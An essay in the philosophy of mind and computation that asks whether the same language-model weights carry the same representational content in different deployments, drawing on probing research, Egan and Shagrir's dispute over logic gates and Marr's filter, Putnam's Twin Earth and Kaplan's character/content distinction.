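# Whether the same model weights have the same content in every deployment

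## Weights, activations and what it is for them to have content

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training it produces a file of numbers called the weights. The company that trained the model can use the same file to run a customer-service agent, a coding assistant, a tutor or a game character, and other firms can download or rent it for their own purposes. Each such use is a deployment, which consists of the weights, instructions, users, a purpose and sometimes tools.

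Researchers who look inside language models often say that one pattern of internal activity represents the plural, another a black piece on a board, and another a statement's being true. Philosophers call what a state represents its content. The same weights are used in many settings, so one can ask whether a given internal state has the same content in all of them, and whether it plays the same role. This matters in practice because an engineer who finds a signal for "this statement is true" in the laboratory will want to rely on it after release. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether two physically identical thinkers could be thinking about different things, and two copies of a language model running on the same prompt are closer to physically identical than any two people are.

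### From a prompt to a probability

Most current language models share a design called the transformer. Goldstein and Levinstein explain it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) with the prompt "The cat sat on the". The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this point the vector for "cat" does not depend on the words around it.

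The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Self-attention moves information between positions. For each token the layer computes how relevant every earlier token is, turns those relevances into proportions that sum to one, and adds to the token's vector a mixture of material from the earlier tokens in those proportions. In this way the vector for "sat" can come to include the fact that a cat did the sitting. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer the program converts the vector at the final position into a score $\ell_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

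$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

"Mat" gets a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the top of one such list of probabilities, from the middle of a real answer: "know" 49.75%, "have" 43.91%, "need" 3.18%. The program picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding, or "temperature zero") or one chosen by a weighted random draw. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

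The weights are the numbers that govern all these steps. Training adjusts them over a vast body of text to make the token that actually came next more probable. Given "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", it raises the probability of "way". A second phase usually adjusts the weights again, towards answers that human or AI raters prefer. After that the weights stay fixed, so ordinary conversations with users don't change them.

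The vectors exist only while the program processes a particular text. They are the activations. In symbols,

$$a = g(x;\, w)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input, $g$ for the transformer's fixed sequence of operations and $a$ for all the activations that result. The input is everything in the model's context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. That includes the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far with the model's own replies, any documents that the software has fetched, and whatever the model's tools have returned.

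Goldstein and Levinstein look for representation in the activations and treat the weights as a more permanent store of learned knowledge. The bearer of content, the thing we attribute it to, could instead be the weights, a single run, a whole conversation, a character that the model plays, or a larger system that includes the tools. People who disagree about what "the model" represents sometimes have different bearers in mind.

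### Directions, probes and steering

A vector of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and many concepts appear to vary along a line in such a space. Suppose someone runs several hundred true statements and several hundred false ones through a model and averages the vectors in each group. The difference between the two averages,

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{true}} - \bar{a}_{\text{false}},$$

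gives a direction. If the concept really does vary along it, the activations for new true statements will lie further along $v$ than those for new false ones.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits on activations to detect a property from them. A linear probe computes $v \cdot a + b$, with fitted $v$ and $b$, and returns "true" when the result is positive. In the best-known example, recounted by Goldstein and Levinstein, Li and colleagues trained a model on transcripts of Othello games, which listed moves such as F5 D6 C3 but didn't include the board or the rules. Probes on the model's activations could still classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

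That result alone doesn't show that the model uses a board. The activations might only preserve the list of moves, while the probe learns the rules of Othello during its own fitting and reconstructs the board from the moves. To test this, researchers edit the part of the activation that the probe decodes as "black" until it decodes as "white", and check whether the predicted moves now fit the edited board. Steering is a routine form of this kind of intervention, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations during a run, $a' = a + \alpha v$, and observe how the output changes. A structure is an inert representation if a probe can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response to the context at hand.

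Information can be easy to decode from a model's activations even when the model makes little use of it. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) studied quantised models, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. They ran identical prompts through 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies and fitted a linear probe to tell which copy an activation came from. At the last token of the prompt, right after the first quantised layer, the probe was correct nearly every time, compared with 33% for guessing. Yet the models answered unreliably when asked about their own bit-width. The activations carry information about the bit-width, much as a person's handwriting carries information about the pen, but it would be odd to conclude that they represent it. With further training, the models learned to report their bit-width, but they failed on rounding methods that the training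 had not covered.

### Vehicle, content and causal role

Talk of "representations" tends to conflate a vehicle, its content and its causal role, which a thermometer can help distinguish. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, here the column of liquid standing at a certain height. Its content is that the air is at 20 °C. Content determines what would make the vehicle correct or incorrect. If direct sun on the bulb raises the column to 30 while the air stays at 20, the thermometer misrepresents the air temperature, even though the liquid is expanding normally. The column's causal role is what causes its height and what its height causes. Warmth expands the liquid, and someone reads the scale and decides not to take a coat.

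A vehicle, its content and its effects can vary separately. If someone moves the thermometer from the garden to a refrigerator, the vehicle (the column) and its physics stay the same, but a reading of 20 is now about the air in the refrigerator. If the thermometer stays in the garden and everyone stops looking at it, the column loses most of its effects but, on most views, keeps its content.

In a language model the vehicle is an activation pattern, or some aspect of one such as its position along a direction. Its causal role includes the features of the input that produce it, its effects on later layers and on the next token, and whatever the output then does in the world. Its content is harder to determine. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that engineers use "representation" for any internal encoding that a model can operate on, whereas philosophers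 usually require more than a correlation. Suppose an activation occurs whenever a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light. The system may have mistaken the horse for a dog, or the activation may have meant "dog, or horse in bad light" all along. The correlations are the same on either reading. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and a theory of content has to solve it to allow for error.

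Many proposed solutions appeal to function, which differs from causal role. A thing's causal role covers only what it actually does or is disposed to do, but it can have a function it is unable to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin although it can no longer do so. This is an etiological function, meaning what selection or a similar process, such as learning, kept the component for. Artefacts also have functions that people give them, as a trackpad has the function of moving a cursor. A language model's deployment function is what people design, deploy or use the system to do. A model can have one etiological function from its training and a dozen deployment functions at once.

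### The two ways a deployment can matter

Two deployments that run the same weights on the same input with the same arithmetic must have the same activations, since $g(x; w)$ has a single value. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, checked this on small models as a control for another experiment. They ran each text twice under identical conditions, and the top-ranked token did not change in any valid run.

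A deployment can therefore affect content in only two ways. It can change the input, and with it the activations, or it can change the surroundings, meaning everything about the deployment that is not in the input, including the state of the world, who the users are, what the deployer wants and what the outputs connect to. A change in surroundings alters content only if content depends on something outside the activations.

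The actual date is part of the surroundings, but a date in the system prompt is input. The results a banking tool returns are also input, while whether the tool moves real money or play money is part of the surroundings, unless some text reveals this. If hospital staff are reading a model's answers and nothing in its context window mentions it, that fact is part of the surroundings too. The effects of the random draw that picks a token count as input, because the chosen token joins the text that the model processes next.

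Software can also alter the input without the user knowing, so the same typed words can reach the model as different inputs. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared programs for running models and found that one of them, Ollama, put an extra start-of-text marker in front of prompts even on a setting meant to pass them through unchanged. Removing the marker raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of school mathematics problems by 8.34 percentage points.

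Changing the input doesn't always change the content. Two prompts that describe the same dog in different words will produce different vectors, but both may well represent the dog. In such cases, we need to explain which differences between vectors change the content. Changing only the model's surroundings raises a different problem, because the vectors stay the same. Their causal role inside the model also stays the same, since the later layers apply the same function to the same numbers. Only their causal role outside the model can vary, as when an output goes to a screen in one deployment and a valve in another.

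Philosophers call content narrow if all internal duplicates share it, and wide if it can differ between duplicates because it depends on their surroundings or history. Two runs with the same weights, input and arithmetic are internal duplicates in the relevant respects, so whatever narrow content they have is the same. According to the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of function-based theories generally take reference to be wide, but one could accept this and still find a use for narrow content. What counts as internal also depends on what is said to have the content. If someone attributes content to a whole system, including its tools, then swapping a tool is an internal change.

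### First answers from six families of theory

Whether surroundings can affect content thus depends on what determines it. The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever always causes it. This fails because of the disjunction problem, since once a small fox has caused Joan's "cat" state, the proposal implies that the state no longer means "cat". The main families of theory can all be read as attempts to improve on this proposal, or as reasons to stop looking for a single fact that determines content.

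| Family | What gives a state its content | First answer: same content in every deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-informational | A state represents what reliably causes it, or what it carries information about. The link holds against certain background conditions. | Yes, while causes and background conditions stay the same. A deployment in a different environment could change the content. |
| Teleosemantic | A state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the rest of the system respond to. The function comes from selection, learning or a similar history. | Yes, if training alone gave the state its function, since every copy shares that training. Open, if later use can supply new functions. |
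| Structural correspondence | States represent things when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. A single state gets its content from its place in the pattern. | Yes, unless the input rearranges the pattern. Surroundings matter if something outside must settle which of several matching domains the pattern is about. |
| Functional role | A state has its content because of what produces it and what it goes on to produce, inferences included. Some versions stop at the system's edge and others take in its dealings with the world. | For the same input, yes on the versions that stop at the edge. On the others, no guarantee. |
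| Interpretationist | A system believes something when attributing that belief makes the best sense of its behaviour. The attribution concerns the whole system over time, and need not match any one internal state. | Not necessarily. Instructions that change how the model behaves can change the best interpretation. |
| Deflationary | The explanatory work lies in describing the mechanism or the function it computes. Content is a gloss that an explainer adds to connect this description with some task. | The mechanism stays the same. The gloss can change with the task. |

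The families overlap and can be combined. Some teleosemantic theories, for instance, explain content by the function of carrying information, and others by the function of mirroring a structure.

Whether language models have content at all is a separate dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models satisfy the conditions set by informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories. Landau and Keren are more reserved. They criticize the claim that large models converge on a representation of one underlying reality. That claim rests on similarities between the activations of different models, and they reply that such similarities cannot establish what a given activation represents. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because Goldstein and Levinstein rely on probes backed up by interventions, which is the kind of causal analysis Landau and Keren ask for. But even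 if that analysis succeeded completely, it would establish content only in the laboratory. Extending the result to another deployment requires a further premise about what fixes content.

### What "identical weights" leaves open

The argument from $a = g(x; w)$ holds only if the arithmetic is the same, which ordinary servers don't guarantee. Computers keep numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to one model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical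 for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Flips like this mostly happen when two words are nearly tied. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, a second run put "have" ahead of "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that changing the batch size flipped between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in five models. The stored internal states stayed close to those of a reference run until the first flip, then diverged sharply. So the rounding itself disturbs the activations only slightly. It has a larger effect when it changes a word in the text, because the two runs then have different inputs.

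Quantising a model changes its weights, so a quantised copy is a different case. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, split the activations of a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, into thousands of separate features and measured how plain rounding of the weights changed each one. At 8 bits, 99.1% of the active features kept nearly the same pattern of activity, but at 4 bits only 12.4% did. Steering seems to survive quantisation better. In *One Vector or Many?* (2026), a selective form of steering still removed 88–92% of toxic output after quantisation, under an 8-bit scheme and a 4-bit scheme different from Duan's.

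## The same mechanism in two settings: a logic gate and a visual filter

Rounding a model's weights changes the mechanism but not its task. Philosophers of computation have mostly worried about the reverse case, in which someone connects an unchanged mechanism to different things. Their simplest example is a single logic gate. It is hard to say which mathematical function the gate computes, let alone what its voltages represent.

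### One gate, two truth tables

A logic gate is an electronic component that turns input voltages into an output voltage by a fixed rule. In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, Oron Shagrir discusses a gate S with two inputs and one output, an example he traces to Ned Block. Each voltage is either high (5 to 10 volts) or low (under 5), and the output is high unless both inputs are low.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
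|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1 (true), S is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. If low means 1, the same S is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. Nothing in the first three columns favours either reading. Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy, meaning that the physical facts about a device fit more than one account of the function it computes.

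Suppose that S controls a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its grasping surface. In Shagrir's first scenario, a pressed sensor sends S a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. The arm moves when one or both sensors are pressed, which the OR reading explains. In his second scenario, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm. This arm moves only when both sensors are pressed, which the AND reading explains. The two gates are identical, so a technician could swap them without affecting either arm.

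The OR reading also works for the second arm if we describe what keeps it still, because the arm stays still whenever the left side or the right side is free of pressure. But Shagrir asked what makes the arm move, so we choose the AND reading partly because we are interested in movement.

Indeterminacy can come from where the line between 0 and 1 is drawn, as well as from relabelling. Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* describes a gate that responds to three ranges of voltage. It outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. It is an AND gate if everything above 5 volts counts as 1, and an OR gate if everything above 2.5 volts does. High voltage means 1 either way. In Shagrir's example, this gate sits next to a second one. With the line at 5 volts, the pair adds single binary digits, but with the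 line at 2.5 volts, both are OR gates and the pair doesn't add.

### Marr's filter and two kinds of content

The target of Shagrir's criticism is Frances Egan, who holds a deflationary view of content. Her main example is a component in David Marr's 1982 theory of vision, which takes in the brightness at each point of the image on the retina and computes

$$\nabla^2 G \ast I(x, y).$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness at a point, $G$ is a bell-shaped blur that removes noise, and $\nabla^2$ (the Laplacian) measures how the rate of change of brightness is changing. For example, in a single row of points with brightnesses 1, 1, 2, 5, 8, 9, 9 and no blurring, the steps between neighbours are 0, 1, 3, 3, 1, 0, and the steps between those are 1, 2, 0, −2, −1. The last list changes sign at the point with brightness 5, where the row passes most steeply from dark to light. Such a sign change, called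 a zero-crossing, marks a sharp change in the image.

*How to Think about Mental Content* (Egan, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of content. The filter's mathematical content is the numbers that its inputs and outputs stand for under this description. Its cognitive content is what theorists say its states represent when they explain a particular ability. Theorists of vision say that the inputs represent light intensities and that structures further along represent edges. The seven numbers listed above could also have been sound levels, and Egan suggests that hearing may use the same kind of filter. The filter would compute the same function in an ear, in a world where light behaved oddly, or in a brain in a vat.

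Egan thinks that the mathematical content belongs to the theory and that the cognitive content is a gloss on it. In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, Egan (2018) takes the theory to include the function, the algorithms that compute it, the structures and processes involved, and some facts about the normal environment, such as that sharp brightness changes that coincide at several scales usually mark the boundary of an object. Together, these can explain how the creature manages to see. "It represents edges" is then shorthand that links the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain. The choice of shorthand depends partly on the question. A biologist who studies a frog's place in its habitat may say that a state in its visual system represents flies, while one who studies how its eye works may say that the state represents small dark moving things. Egan doubts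 that any natural relation between the state and the world makes one of these descriptions uniquely right.

### Visua and the edgedow

Egan adapted a thought experiment from Gabriel Segal to show how this kind of content can change while the mechanism doesn't. In it, Visua is a component that computes the depth of nearby surfaces from small differences between the two eyes' images. Its states vary with edges in the scene, and textbooks describe it as representing edges. Twin Earth, an imaginary planet borrowed from Hilary Putnam's argument about the meaning of words, has a physically identical component, Twin Visua. Light behaves differently there, so Twin Visua's states vary with shadows instead of the edges of objects. Tracking shadows helps the creatures of Twin Earth see their surroundings, so Twin Visua is also a visual mechanism.

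In Egan's story, a publisher asks the writer of a popular textbook on edge detection for an edition that will sell on both planets. The mechanism tracks edges on Earth and shadows on Twin Earth, so neither word works for both. The writer invents the "edgedow", a property that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall sharply. Readers dislike the new word, and they need an appendix for each planet to learn what they wanted to know, which was how the creature sees what is where. The publisher drops the plan for an edition that would serve every possible world and commissions a separate interpretation for each planet.

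Egan says that the content *edgedow* is still wide, even though both duplicates share it. Narrow content has to be common to all possible duplicates, and a third could exist on a Triplet Earth, where light behaves in yet another way and the mechanism tracks something that is neither an edge nor a shadow. One could stretch the word to cover that case as well, but a fourth planet would raise the same problem. An edgedow is also part of the scene, so a mechanism's relation to edgedows is a relation to its surroundings. Egan concludes that an interpretation fit for every environment would probably assign nothing that looks like ordinary content.

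### Burge, Segal and Davies on perception

The parable belongs to an older dispute about how to interpret Marr. In 1986 Tyler Burge argued that psychology, including Marr's theory, classifies perceptual states partly by their relation to the perceiver's environment. If Burge is right, a neuron-for-neuron duplicate in a different environment can be in different psychological states from the original.

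Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, considers two reasons for thinking so. Theorists often describe a perceptual mechanism's inputs by their usual causes in the outside world. They also appear to build facts about that world into the mechanism. For example, Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four non-coplanar points on a rigid body are enough to recover its shape. A mechanism that treats every object as rigid will usually be right in a world like ours, where most objects are rigid.

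Egan answers that describing states by their outside causes is a convenient way to refer to them, but that the theory must be able to identify them without those descriptions. In her view, the mechanism contains the rigidity assumption only in the sense that it succeeds when the assumption is true. The same mechanism could exist in a world of jelly, where it would carry out the same calculations and get the shapes wrong. She also cites Marr, who accepted the formula as an adequate description of what the retina does and warned readers not to mistake the early structures he called "edges" and "bars" for the edges of objects.

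Segal agreed with Burge that Marr's theory assigns contents. But the early structures vary reliably with features of the image, whatever lies beyond it, and Segal concluded that the contents, including that of "edge", are narrow. Egan sees no reason to assign such content, because a theory of vision has to explain how a creature finds out about its surroundings. Attributing states about the surroundings, rather than the image, helps explain this.

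Martin Davies imagined the same mechanism in two different senses instead of on two different planets. His "visex" is a part of the visual system that computes the surface structure of objects from the difference between the two eyes' images. A physically identical part, the "audex", computes a property of sounds in another creature's auditory system. Davies argued from this case that a computational theory must take into account more than a component's physical make-up. Egan argues instead that the theory should count the two parts as one kind of component, because if surgeons swapped them, neither creature would behave differently or notice anything. Shagrir agrees with Davies on the classification, provided that seeing and hearing rely on different groupings of the component's physical states, as AND and OR did in the three-range gate. In that case, he argues, theorists of vision would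 cite one structure and theorists of hearing the other, and each would be right to ignore the rest.

The exchange of parts shows that the visex and the audex respond alike wherever they sit. It can't settle whether theories should classify them together, because nobody in the dispute expects the creatures to behave differently. One advantage of Burge's side is that it explains error naturally. When a shadow in poor light sets off Visua's edge state on Earth, Visua makes a mistake, whereas the same response to a shadow on Twin Earth would be correct. Egan accepts this but confines the mistake to the gloss. Visua performs its usual calculation, which in poor light isn't enough to see what is there. That seems sufficient to explain why the creature stumbles.

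### Is the computation a gloss as well?

Egan holds a deflationary view of content but is a realist about computation. In her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, she says computational structures are as real as written texts and maps. Shagrir objects that the two views are incompatible. If specific content, such as pressure on the left sensor, is a gloss and also determines whether S is an OR gate or an AND gate, then what S computes is partly a gloss too.

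He argues by elimination that content does determine what S computes. The physical make-up of S can't, since it is the same in both scenarios. The construction of the sensors can't either, because theorists would say the computation hadn't changed if we replaced the sensors with differently built ones that passed on the same information. The remaining candidate is how the voltages relate to things in the environment or, in a conscious creature, to its experiences, and he takes these relations to be the features we associate with content. He doesn't claim that every change of content changes the computation. A neuron that fires weakly for green things and strongly for red ones would still compute the same function if it came to fire weakly for round things and strongly for rectangular ones. He thinks the computation depends on something more abstract, such as whether all the things that go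 with one range of firing belong to a single class.

Egan argues in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the deciding facts are causal. In one set-up S receives high voltages when someone presses the sensors, and in the other it receives low ones. If we know this and how S responds to each voltage, we can work out how the arm will move. In her view, saying that the voltages represent pressure explains nothing further and doesn't fix what S computes, though the causal facts may lead us to say it.

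Egan is right about the arm. An engineer with the wiring diagram and the voltage table could predict its every movement without using the word "represent". But the engineer wouldn't need the word "OR" either, which is a problem for her view that a device's mathematical content is essential to it and doesn't depend on its environment. If the wiring outside S decides whether S computes OR or AND, then the function does depend on the environment. If the voltage table alone is the computation, S computes the same thing everywhere, but that thing is neither OR nor AND in particular. Shagrir points out that mathematical content would then be as much a gloss as any other content.

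The second option seems to require Egan to give up less. She already says that Visua and Twin Visua compute the same *class* of mathematical functions. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, she calls mathematical content a trivial consequence of describing a system as computing a function, and says the point of the description is to capture the system's causal organisation. She can be a realist about that organisation, which all the readings in the class share, but she would have to give up the claim that one particular mathematical content belongs to the device itself.

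Philosophers called mechanists try to determine which computation a system performs without appealing to content. According to Shagrir, Gualtiero Piccinini does this in his 2015 account by considering a component's immediate causes and effects, which here would be the sensors and the arm. Shagrir replies that the indeterminacy can return for the whole system, including its sensors and motor. Other mechanists, including Piccinini in later work, leave the labels 0 and 1 out of the theory of computation. That removes the puzzle about OR and AND in gate S, but it doesn't determine where to draw the line in the three-range gate.

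Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (2025), appeal to functions that involve distant things in the environment when other facts don't settle which computation a system performs. They also hold that nothing actually computes outside a functional context. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, finds a tension in mechanist accounts that rely on functions. A computation is supposed to be the same whatever material it runs on, but a component's function depends on its particular physical properties. If the appeal to distant functions succeeds, and if a deployer's purpose can supply such a function, then moving a model to a new job could change what it computes without changing any of its activations.

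### Cells that respond to faces

Egan's critics have also looked for a real science in which content does work that the mathematics can't. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, proposes research by Chang and Tsao on cells in the brains of macaques that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. A cell's response was roughly the dot product

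$$r = a \cdot f,$$

where $f$ is the list of numbers for the face and $a$ is the cell's own "axis", a list that records how strongly the cell responds to each of them. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. All of them compute a dot product, so Heemskerk concludes that the researchers tell the two types apart by their content.

Egan could reply that cells with different axes compute different functions. For example, if each face is described by just two numbers, a cell with axis (1, 0) responds to the face (3, 5) with 3, and a cell with axis (0, 1) responds with 5. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and says that no mathematical principle explains why a cell's axis has the values it has, and that without the link to real faces we would have no explanation of face recognition. That is true, but the link is a fact about which faces cause which responses, and Egan's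 theory already allows for such facts.

Heemskerk also argues that a change in a cell's content would change the system. He imagines that all faces become flat, like those of mannequins, and that each gives off a distinctive sound, which the cells come to encode instead of shape. The animal would then either lose the ability to recognise faces or have to recognise them in a new way. But he stipulates that the receptors feeding these cells respond to the sounds, so the system receives new input. Visua is a harder case for him because nothing differs inside the two duplicates. His example supports the view that content matters when a system's input changes, but leaves open whether it matters when only the surroundings change.

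Heemskerk holds that a cell's content should include only what the areas that receive its signals can extract, which rules out the neural counterpart of an inert representation. This restriction seems right whichever side wins, because researchers can often decode more from a group of cells than the rest of the brain can. He cites Grootswagers and colleagues, who found that only some of the information they could decode was related to behaviour.

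In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies raise a different objection to Egan's realism. Neuroscientists find a vehicle by searching for activity that varies with some feature of the stimulus or of behaviour, and Mace and Roskies conclude that researchers must assign the vehicle a content before they can find it. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the feature helps determine the content but is not the content itself. A provisional label can guide the search for a structure, and researchers can revise the label once they know how the structure works.

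### Two deployments of one network

These philosophers were writing about gates, brains and imagined creatures. Applying their arguments to language models is an inference that they don't draw in these works.

We can rebuild the gate with a language model. Suppose two factories send the same model the same prompt, which gives four examples in an arbitrary code: KK gives K, KM gives K, MK gives K, and MM gives M. The prompt ends with a new pair of letters for the model to complete. In the first factory, K stands for pressure on a sensor and a reply of K moves the arm, so pressure on either sensor is enough. In the second, M stands for pressure and a reply of M moves the arm, so both sensors must be pressed. The prompt contains no information about what the letters stand for. If both factories run the model with the same arithmetic, the activations are identical.

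Egan would say that the model carries out one computation, with a different gloss in each factory. Shagrir would say that it computes OR in the first factory and AND in the second. A mechanist in Piccinini's style would want to know about the sensors and the arms. Measuring the activations could not show who is right, because all three expect the same activations.

The surroundings of a single direction in one of the model's layers vary less than the gate's did. Davies could put the same component into an eye and an ear because its neighbours were different in each. A direction's neighbours are the earlier and later layers, which come with the weights. The labelling is still partly arbitrary, since a probe that reads positive values along $v$ as "true" could equally well use $-v$ and read positive values as "false". But if we choose the labels by what produces the state and how later layers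 respond to it, the choice will be the same in every deployment that receives the same input. So will the answer to Heemskerk's question of what the later layers can extract. Like the experimental features in Egan's reply to Mace and Roskies, the labelled sentences that researchers use to find a direction help to locate the state but don't by themselves settle what it represents in a new setting.

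The state could still represent different things beyond the text in different deployments. Suppose a state responds to angry messages. One firm uses the model to answer customers, and another uses it to train staff, with actors writing complaints on instruction. If the same message arrives at both firms, with no context to distinguish the two settings, the state correlates with real annoyance at the first and with an actor's instructions at the second. An engineer could invent a combined category like "edgedow" to cover both, but "angry wording" is already available and is true of the text itself.

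Egan rejected the corresponding move for vision because the theory had to explain how creatures learn about the scene in front of them. With a language model, we often want to explain which word comes next, and features of the text may be enough to explain that. So by Egan's own standard, an engineer who studies prediction could assign the state the same content in both firms, while a manager who wants to know whether customers are upset would assign it a content that fits only the first firm. They would also disagree about errors. If an actor's message ended up in the real queue, the engineer would judge the state correct about the wording, but the manager would judge it wrong because the message didn't come from an angry customer.

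## The same sentence deployed in two worlds

The engineer and the manager disagree about a state inside the model. Users see only its sentences, and two copies of the same sentence can also be about different things. Hilary Putnam argued this in 1975 with the original Twin Earth thought experiment, which the story of Visua draws on.

### Water on Twin Earth

In Putnam's story, Twin Earth seems exactly like Earth, but the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition from H₂O, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. The inhabitants speak what sounds like English and call the liquid "water". Nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet, so an Earth speaker and her twin believe the same things about what they call "water", namely that it is clear, falls as rain and quenches thirst.

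Putnam claims that their words nevertheless refer to different liquids. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) explain in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that an Earth speaker who learned the facts could truly say that Twin Earth has no water, and a Twin Earth speaker could truly say the same about Earth. They reject the suggestion that "water" only began to refer to H₂O when chemists analysed it, on the grounds that the chemists discovered what water was and didn't give the word a new meaning. If so, the two words differed in reference all along, although the speakers' beliefs and experiences matched. The difference came from each word's history, since one community had always used it for H₂O and the other for XYZ.

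In Putnam's second example, the difference comes from other people's knowledge. Many speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, she still says something false, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

Two runs of a model can be exact duplicates. A real person and her twin could not be, because the human body is mostly water and Putnam's Twin Earth has a different liquid in its place. But Putnam's speakers learned their language on different planets, whereas two deployments of the same weights share their training. A word the model learned in training therefore has the same history in both deployments, though a word that first appears in the prompt may have a different history in each.

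### Two products called Atlas

In a hypothetical case, one firm sells payroll software called Atlas, and another sells a ship-tracking service called Atlas. Both run support bots on the same weights with the same system prompt: "Answer customers' questions about Atlas. Atlas is operating normally." A customer of each firm types "Is Atlas down?", and each bot replies "No, Atlas is running normally." The input and the arithmetic are the same for both bots, so all the activations are too.

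That morning the payroll software has crashed and the ship tracker is working. Most people would call the first answer false and the second true. Both customers live in the same world and ask at the same moment, so a difference in the facts can't explain this. The answers must differ in content, with one about the payroll software and the other about the ship tracker.

Both answers might instead share a more general content, such as "the product you are asking about is running". But whether that is true also depends on which customer is asking and what they asked.

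### Character and content

In the 1970s David Kaplan distinguished two things that people call the meaning of an expression. Its character is a rule that takes a context, such as who is speaking and when, and returns a content. The content is what the expression contributes to the claim that someone makes in that context. In symbols,

$$\text{content} = \text{character}(\text{context}).$$

The character of "I" picks out the speaker. When Ann and Bob each say "I am hungry", they use the same character but express different contents, one about Ann and one about Bob. "Today is wet", said on Monday, and "Yesterday was wet", said on Tuesday, have different characters but express the same content about Monday. The speaker and the time aren't enough to determine what "this file" refers to, so the speaker also has to point at a file, attach it or have it in mind.

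Language models produce all three expressions. Suppose a system prompt gives the date as 5 March, the real date is 6 March, and the bot writes "The offer ends today". By the ordinary rule, "today" refers to the day the sentence is produced, so the sentence is about 6 March, although the model worked from 5 March. The rule has exceptions. A recorded message that says "I'm not here now" is about the time when somebody hears it, not the time when it was recorded.

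What "this file" refers to depends partly on the surroundings, even when the model has the whole file in its input. If two users upload identical copies and both get the answer "This file contains an error", each answer is about that user's own copy.

It is harder to say what "I" refers to. When a bot writes "I can refund you", the "I" might refer to the firm, to the character in the system prompt, or to nobody. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, argue that neither a model nor a character it plays occupies the kind of space that would give "I" and "here" suitable referents.

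Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a public-safety system, Lockdown, that prints "safe" for a user in Oslo and "unsafe" for one in Stockholm. Each verdict is about the user's own city, so "safe" means roughly "safe here". They point out that a theory must specify what counts as an output's context and what makes an output context-sensitive. Without both, Kaplan's framework can't assign the output a content.

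### Weights as a rule

These cases suggest that a model's weights determine at most a rule that assigns a content to each context. If so, an engineer could know everything about the mechanism and still not know which Atlas an answer is about, just as someone can know what "today" means without knowing the date. This would also explain how the same weights can produce a sentence that is true at one firm and false at another.

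The words "at most" are needed because the weights supply only part of the rule. They determine which string the model is likely to produce for an input. The conventions of a language then determine what the string expresses in a context:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;\text{weights}\;} s, \qquad (s, k) \xrightarrow{\;\text{conventions}\;} p,$$

where $x$ is the input, $s$ the string, $k$ the context and $p$ the content. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give an example that fits this picture, although they use it for another purpose. "There is something in the boot" can be about the luggage space of a car in British English, but in Canadian English it is about footwear. If a model prints the sentence in London and in Toronto, readers will take it differently, and nothing in the weights explains why.

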